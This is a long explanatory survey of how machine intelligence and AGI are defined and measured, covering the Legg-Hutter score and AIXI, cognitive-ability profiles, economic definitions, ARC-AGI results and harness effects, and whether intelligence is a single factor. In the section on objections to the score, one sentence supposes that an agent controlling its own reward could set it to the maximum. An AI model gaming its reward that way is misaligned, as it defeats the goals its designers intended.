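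Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of machine. Given the first action of AIXI as defined on one machine, a second machine can be chosen that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Measured on the second machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible.

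AIXI's own behaviour also depends on the machine. This is more surprising, because one might expect experience to correct a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter start with any computable routine, such as pressing the left button forever. They add a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the routine, but gives no further reward once it deviates. They give hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a small weight of ε/2. While AIXI follows the routine, both make identical predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, AIXI's expected reward for pressing anything else is below 0.01, so it keeps pressing left as long as its expected reward for doing so is above 0.01. The machine that assigns these weights needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the original one.

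Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it guessed, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of mistakes. AIXI would have to take a risk to find out that hell isn't there, and given its starting weights, it judges that the risk isn't worth taking.

An obvious response is to use a natural machine rather than a rigged one. Legg and Joel Veness tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They tested several learning agents in environments made from random programs for a very simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference to the results. This suggests that the measure can rank agents of clearly different ability, but it is weaker evidence that it can rank A and B, which are good at different things.

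Nobody has found a principled definition of a "natural" machine either. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the chosen machine and a standard one be able to imitate each other with short programs, but this still requires choosing the standard machine. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

### Other objections

Most computable environments are of no interest to anyone. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The weights make the problem worse by favouring simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or fewer decide almost the whole score. If an environment for running a hospital took 1,000 bits to specify, surely far too few, perfect performance there would add at most 1 part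 in 10^301 to the score.

This objection is a little weaker than it looks, because a simple environment can be very hard. K measures only the length of a program, not how long it runs. The rules of Go are short, and so is a program that plays it perfectly by trying every possible game, although no real computer could finish running it. An agent that did well against such an opponent would be impressive, but it might still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as running a hospital.

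*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Genewein and colleagues, whose DeepMind report measures superintelligence against tens of thousands of experts, reply that the weights follow from first principles in the mathematics of information. The weights on an infinite list can't all be equal and still add up to a finite total, but they don't have to halve with every bit, and a hospital buying software would have good reason to choose different weights.

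A single reward number may also fail to capture some goals. A person might want an agent to be both honest and kind without having any rate at which to trade one for the other. Legg and Hutter reply that whoever designs the environment can make the reward depend on anything computable. They concede that an agent with control over its own reward could set it to the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They would have preferred a separate goal system that judges the state of the world, but they made it part of the environment to keep the formula simple. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) loosens the reward assumption by defining value for a general utility function, with a sum of rewards as one case.

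Comparing AIXI directly with a chatbot is misleading, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, while a chatbot is the product of a learning algorithm already trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training method together, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Alternatively, one could compare the trained model with an AIXI given the same training data. Even then, a specialised model might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI is guaranteed to lead only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

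Finally, AIXI can't be part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's predictions may therefore never become accurate when it deals with agents of its own kind, and extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. This limitation matters for superintelligence because a world with one superintelligent system may well have several.

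### Computable approximations

José Hernández-Orallo's C-test (1998), which also draws on Solomonoff induction, is older than the score. Test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test grades each sequence by a variant of K that also counts running time, which makes the complexity computable. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test that uses language models as its reference. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and a chosen weight for each. This gives a usable number, but somebody still has to pick the tasks, which Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

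MC-AIXI-CTW (2011), the best-known approximation of AIXI, considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited stretch of recent history, rather than all programs, and it samples simulated futures instead of planning perfectly. Kim and Lee's alternative, AIQI, learns to predict its own future reward directly, without simulating the environment. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random to keep exploring. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if the correct predictor is among those it considers. This is the first such proof for an agent without a model of its environment. They tested a computable version only on small problems: rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, a tiny form of poker, and a four-by-four grid.

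Language models may be a more promising route. Their training minimises the same logarithmic penalty that appears in Solomonoff's guarantee, and a perfectly trained model would predict with a mixture over the processes behind its training data. If those processes included all computable ones with the right weights, the result would be Solomonoff induction. Researchers dispute how close real models come to this, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. Genewein and colleagues find the theoretical argument suggestive but "neither complete nor conclusive".

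A real model would only approximate the ideal mixture, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much prediction error this can add. If a model's total penalty is on average η bits worse than the ideal, its extra prediction error in a particular environment μ can still be as large as roughly η × 2^(K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. With η at 0.01 and a complexity of 20 bits, that is about 10,000, although the average over all environments stays around 0.01. This is possible because the model's mistakes can be concentrated in situations that almost never arise in training but always arise in that environment.

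The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem because it is the same kind of average. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent could fail there completely and lose only about a millionth of a point. An agent could therefore fail completely at any given complicated task and still have a near-perfect score.

Acting on the predictions can make them less accurate. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent that plans with an approximate model and so chooses which situations the model must predict. Such an agent tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates, which training may rarely have covered. If the agent reaches some situations 100 times as often as they occur in the training data, the worst-case error can also be 100 times as large. These results hold for any architecture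 that meets the assumptions, but Suwandi cautions that nobody has shown that any deployed model meets them.

### A continuum instead of a test

Nobody can calculate the exact Legg-Hutter score of a current AI system. Genewein and colleagues don't attempt to, and they call their use of the score "not literal". They place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum that runs from simple programs, past people, to AIXI, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which limits what an engine can do but doesn't explain how to build one.

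Positions on the continuum also depend on the choice of reference machine, since two systems can score far apart on one machine and equally on another. If one system did better than the other in every environment, it would rank higher under any choice of weights. Leike and Hutter's proof rules that out when the list includes all computable environments, but it doesn't apply to a list limited to tasks that people care about. On such a list, a system that met the DeepMind bar would outrank one at the level of the median person unless most of the weight fell on the few tasks where it did not do better.

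Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". They warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and describe a softer one that would give such tasks more weight without excluding others. Either way, someone has to decide which tasks interest people, so the definition is no longer independent of humans.

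## Definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence

Researchers test whether a system is an AGI by comparing it with people on tasks that people can do. They disagree about which tasks to use, and a system that passes one test can fail another. Some take tasks from the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's charter refers instead to paid work, and the AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns something new.

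### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has shaped most major IQ tests since the late 1990s. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so the theory treats both as measures of the same ability.

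Hendrycks and his co-authors take ten broad abilities from the theory, set tasks for each, and score each ability out of 10. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a connected passage | 6 | 10 |
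| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep a short list of digits in mind and update it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a short text exactly after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Notice what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
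| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 57 points (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3), more than twice GPT-4's total. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A chatbot's network normally doesn't change while people use it, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless other software saves the text and feeds it back in.

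These scores are old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, the newer of which dates from 2025. Producing a new profile takes some work because the definition specifies kinds of task, which people have to assess by hand. Testers can therefore use the best tests available at the time, but two testers could arrive at different totals.

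Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover topics such as the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many chemists couldn't answer the second. The definition isn't meant to require the combined knowledge of all educated people, but most individual adults would probably lose a few points, and a deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing.

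### Objections to adding up the points

An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could therefore look general while failing completely at something essential, as GPT-5 does with memory. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

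Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes that product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 0.

Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends heavily on the number he chose. With the scores in the table, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives 15%, while a hundredth gives 39%.

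A strict geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that gets 3 points for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary total would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. The 3-point rise seems too small for a system that has just gained some lasting memory, and the 54-point rise is surely too big.

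His final measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He worked from slightly different scores, with GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%. He argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 scored at most about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's tests. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test long-term memory, so a system could do far better on it and still remember nothing the next day.

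Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all the abilities equally. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so he thinks the two failures shouldn't lower the score by the same amount. He suggests weights that depend mostly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. His sample weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-5 scores about 64%, higher than its original score, partly because memory storage, the ability whose absence worried him most, counts for 7% instead of 10%.

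His complaint about timing is stronger. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, and a single round of testing would record only the 70%. One of his remedies is to teach a system something and test it again after a delay, with no notes or database to help. Another is to check whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change. He measures this with a correlation, which would oddly still give a perfect mark to a system whose scores all fell by half, because the pattern would be the same.

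These disagreements affect how far away AGI looks, but not which systems qualify. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100 only with full marks in every ability, and then all of these averages are 100%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which compares definitions of AGI, raises a problem that reweighting can't fix. Psychologists validated these tests on people, and nobody has shown that they measure the same abilities in machines. For example, someone who repeats a list of digits has to hold them in mind, while a language model can look back at them in the text of the conversation.

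### Economic value

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has only two jobs, and care workers put in 70% of the hours and get 40% of the pay, while engineers account for the rest. A machine that outperforms every engineer but can't do care work would outperform people at most of the work measured by pay, but only 30% of it measured by hours.

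Prices also change once the machine is on sale. If pay for engineering falls by nine-tenths, engineering's share of all pay falls from 60% to 13%, so the machine no longer does most of the valuable work, although it is as capable as before. A definition can avoid this problem by counting the jobs that exist at a fixed date. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold from forecasting work under which AI must be *able* to do more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers use it. This fixes the list of jobs, but it is hard to show that a machine could do a job without having it do the job.

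Profit is an even worse guide than value, because it depends on competition. If three companies sold equally good AGIs, they would undercut one another until the price was close to the cost of running them. Customers would get nearly all the benefit, and the companies might make little money. A company with a mediocre product and no rivals could earn far more.

Even a perfect measure of economic effect would not measure intelligence. Self-service checkouts replaced a lot of cashiers' work without matching cashiers' intelligence. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers simply because it is cheap, and that it can also match people at kinds of thinking that nobody pays for. The charter's definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know what AI will do to jobs. Whether current systems meet it is unclear, because deciding would require evidence about how much of people's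 work AI can take over.

### Efficiency of learning

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. If one student becomes a decent chess player after ten games and another needs ten thousand to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A company can therefore improve a model's performance with extra training examples without making the model more intelligent.

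François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that most people find easy and that are hard to prepare for. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. This requires only basic knowledge, such as how to count and recognise objects.

AI systems have taken less time to reach high scores on each version of ARC-AGI than on the one before. Chollet said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power.

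ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that by the end of that year the best commercial model had reached 37.6% and the best entry in its public competition 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

Competition entries can run offline, which reduces the risk of test tasks leaking. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, acknowledges some risk of leaks for the tasks behind the interim leaderboard, because they have passed through commercial companies' systems.

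A model can score well on ARC-AGI-2 without broad ability. Faisal mentions one with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is close to the score of the best commercial model a year earlier, but a network that small can hardly do most of the other things the commercial model could.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard and was based on an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training. This kind of success is awkward to interpret under Chollet's definition, because a developer who spends months adapting a system to one type of puzzle has done part of the learning.

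### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with hundreds of simple games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to try things and work out what counts as winning.

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Because it leaves out people who didn't finish, the baseline is probably a little better than a typical person's performance.

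The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026, and by July it was still only 7.78%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and found that models often understood what an action did locally but misunderstood how the game worked.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, which is the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets long. Results from December show similar gaps between harnesses.

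| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for talking of an AGI era based on the higher figure. In July, OpenAI had already argued in relation to GPT-5.6 Sol that discarding a model's reasoning makes it hard for the model to learn over time. It also said that its models keep their reasoning both in training and in its products.

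OpenAI's argument seems fair with respect to memory. The people in the baseline group could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same software. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which no model yet does.

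Other harnesses provide much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it. For any game that scored below 80, they reran the model at a higher setting and kept the better result. The people in the baseline group could not write and run code, so the comparison is between people and a model with tools.

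### What a perfect score shows

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% shows that a model with the right memory features can learn a short, unfamiliar game with no more trial and error than people need. ARC Prize had expected this ability to keep distinguishing people from AI. Even the September model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This is efficiency only in the number of actions. ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 for each game they completed, including a $5 bonus. At that rate, the $18,817 it spent on the 99.9% run would have paid for more than a thousand completed games, while ARC-AGI-3 contains only hundreds of games. The action count also starts with the first move of a game, so it excludes everything the model read in training. Joscha Bach, who wants a system that learns well from much less text, could accept the result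 and still say that Astra is an inefficient learner.

The games are also limited by their fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. Its tests are much more informative when a system fails. A model that can't do something ordinary people find easy lacks an ability that people have, but a model that passes may still lack others.

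Even a very hard test can leave out abilities that most people have. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Very few people could get close to that, so the score is strong evidence of mathematical ability. But it is no evidence that Astra can remember a colleague's preferences from one week to the next, which nearly every adult can do.

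### One claim under several definitions

People often argue that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones checked this argument against each family of definitions, with evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | What it measures | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on chosen tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
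| Economic | Ability to replace paid workers | Undecided |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Performance and breadth | No |
| Cognitive profile | All ten abilities | No |
| Learning efficiency | Skill at unfamiliar tasks | No |

A further group of writers rejects the idea of a single definition and so gives no verdict.

The claim that a system outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks passes under the performance definition because whoever makes it can choose the tasks. A pocket encyclopedia and a calculator would together beat most adults on quite a lot of tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" also lends the claim credibility, but Hendrycks and his co-authors use it for a much stricter test, which requires a system to match the adult across the whole profile of abilities.

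One person chose the definitions, scored them and wrote the version of the claim under test, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to repeat the assessment. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The "no" for learning efficiency was based on ARC-AGI-2, where the best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. The equivalent figure is now 91.25%. A new assessment would have to use ARC-AGI-3, where the answer depends on the harness. The "no" for the cognitive profile was based on GPT-5's scores, and it could change if current models have gained some long-term memory.

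### Whether AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). NDTV notes that OpenAI's official documents for the model did not formally declare AGI. Gizmodo reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in the year, and treats the change of tone as hype. OpenAI benefits if people believe that AGI has arrived, which is a good reason to want someone else to apply the test, though it doesn't show that Brockman is wrong.

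Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who date AGI to the first large language models, have a better argument. They pointed out that those models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a narrow task, but doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. To predict the end of a detective story, for instance, it helps to know who did it. He argued that mastering language therefore makes an unlimited range of other tasks possible, and that current models can call on other programs where they are weak.

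Language and reasoning are at least partly separate in the human brain. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can sometimes still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. He may well be right, but a system that will attempt anything and does most of it badly is general in his sense. That system would fail every test in this section that compares a system with people.

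Another argument is practical and doesn't depend on how the models work. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid tasks, refusing to call it artificial general intelligence because it is bad at puzzles or forgets things can seem pedantic. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition people should use, as long as those who make it are open that they are arguing about the definition. The argument is weakest on memory, because forgetting makes a practical difference. An employee who remembered nothing from the day before would need very good notes, and somebody would have to check them for accuracy.

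Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, tried Astra and told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. This is a weak objection to calling Astra an AGI, because a machine that could do *everything* Goertzel can do would be one under almost any definition, even if it could do nothing more. A stronger objection would identify things that he can do and Astra can't.

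He does suggest one, that Astra lacks a creative spark. This has become hard to defend in mathematics. AI agents had already proved the Navier–Stokes result when his remark appeared, and Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The ARC Prize team describes these as cases where AI worked exhaustively through a problem that people had already stated precisely. The team is now building ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas of its own, and hopes to release it in early 2027.

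## Whether intelligence is one quantity

A machine can be superintelligent, or above people in intelligence, only if there is some way to rank the two. Any two people can be ranked by height, but two pieces of furniture can't always be ranked by size, because a wardrobe can be taller than a table and also narrower. If intelligence is more like the size of furniture, "more intelligent than any human" may not mean anything definite.

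### Many abilities instead of one

In a 2017 essay against the idea of superhuman AI, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, described intelligence as many kinds of thinking, which different animals and machines have in different amounts. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which hardly any person could do. On this view, nobody can say which of two minds is smarter without specifying the kind of thinking being compared.

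François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in an essay from that same year that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He thinks intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and its surroundings, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that others made, and that a cleverer brain wouldn't achieve much on its own.

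Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even people don't have general intelligence. In their view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They also say that people feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

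Demis Hassabis of DeepMind replied that the brain is general in the way a computer is, since given enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have very little time, memory or data. Both points seem right, but neither shows whether a machine could outdo people at the things people do.

They instead propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. This is about as demanding as Bostrom's superintelligence, but it's defined by what a system can learn instead of how well it already performs. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. But a system might learn chess quickly and plumbing slowly, so combining those speeds into one number brings back the problem they started with.

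### The no-free-lunch theorem

Part of their case rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. Every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so no method is best in general. A similar result for prediction is easy to check by hand.

Suppose a forecaster sees four days of weather, each wet or dry, and has to predict the fifth. There are 2^5 = 32 possible five-day sequences. Each four-day history begins two of them, one ending wet and one ending dry, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The rules "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" are therefore each right in 16 of the 32 sequences.

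If the theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people being better at prediction than mice, because it applies to every predictor. Its result holds for all of them because it averages over every sequence with equal weight, but in real weather some sequences are more likely than others. If each day matches the one before 70% of the time, "same as yesterday" is right 70% of the time and "opposite of yesterday" only 30%.

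Nearly all the sequences the theorem averages over are noise. Fewer than one in 500 long strings of bits have a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself. The real world is much more regular. Objects mostly stay where people leave them, and the same physics applies everywhere, so a method that exploits such regularities can do well at many tasks. The Legg-Hutter score reflects a similar assumption by giving simple environments more weight.

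Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist should beat it. That follows only if the system has to learn each task separately, but someone who has learned algebra already knows part of what physics and accounting require. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, but note that other tasks compete for the same parameters, which worsens performance on each.

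Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But they allow that a single system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. That is a large concession, because a definition based on performance applies however a system is organised inside.

### Power and praise

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the discussion should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology has greatly increased human power, and AI is another technology that people can use. They also expect limits to how well some tasks can be done. For example, they doubt that AI will forecast world events much better than trained teams of people, because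 so much depends on chance.

The distinction between intelligence and power is a good one, since a machine could plan a military campaign better than any general and have no army. But this is an objection to what people infer from superintelligence, not to the idea itself, because a machine could be both superintelligent and powerless. The two properties are still related, since persuading people, earning money and designing weapons are all partly mental work.

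Another objection is that "intelligent" expresses approval as well as describing something. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested". Two people can agree on every fact about how a country holds its elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because the word also expresses approval and they approve of different things. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" shares several features of such concepts, since it expresses approval, has many parts, and is revised when new cases come up. He leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that every side accepts a common example. If he is right, better evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument by itself.

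Any single score involves value judgements. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an "Intelligence Index" that gives a quarter of the weight to each of knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. Avoiding made-up answers when the model doesn't know the right one counts for 5%. That may suit a software company, but a hospital would probably want to give it much more weight.

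### A common factor in test scores

Whether abilities go together is partly a factual question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers summarise this with a single factor, which is roughly a weighted sum of the test scores, chosen to account for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variance that the best such sum explains is

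share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

One factor explains 20% of the variance in scores on five tests if the tests are unrelated (correlation r = 0) and 100% if they always agree (r = 1). In people, one factor typically explains 40 to 50%.

Several groups have tested AI models the same way. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger factor in newer data. So did Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, with far fewer models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found a weaker factor in a wider range of tests.

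| Study | Models | Tests | Variance one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About half |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%, but also finds up to three factors stronger than chance would produce. An early exception is a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate but correlated factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

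Epoch AI is confident enough in the common factor to give each model a single number, the Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places every model's capability and every test's difficulty on one scale. This lets researchers compare old and new models even if they never took the same test.

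Some of the agreement between tests arises because models improve over time. A model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on practically everything, so any two tests that include both will seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical rank correlation of 0.73 and notes that wide date ranges push such figures up. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71, and the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77%, the same share he found. Removing the trend weakens the common factor, but it is still strong.

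He also found signs that it is weakening, but in far too few models to establish a decline. It explained 92% of the variance on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards.

The tests were also fairly similar. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because none of their tests involved spatial ability.

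### Why the factor exists

A common factor in test scores doesn't show that there is one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all.

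Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in the variation its main factor doesn't explain. Some of that variation fits a second factor, which is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on this factor if they are good at working through tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently didn't spread to advanced mathematics.

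Reynolds takes a position in between. He compares intelligence to a biological species, whose members share many features because reproduction and common ancestry keep those features together. Similarly, a person whose working memory fails under stress can rely more on long-term knowledge. He therefore proposes retesting AI systems under changed conditions.

### Uneven abilities

A strong common factor can exist even when abilities are very uneven, because factor analysis uses only the differences between test-takers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so that test would contribute nothing to a comparison of the two, however serious the weakness. Models that all have the same gaps can therefore fit on one scale and still have a very different pattern of abilities from people.

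There is some evidence that AI models are weak in the same abilities. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated 18 abilities for six AI systems and found larger differences between abilities than between model families.

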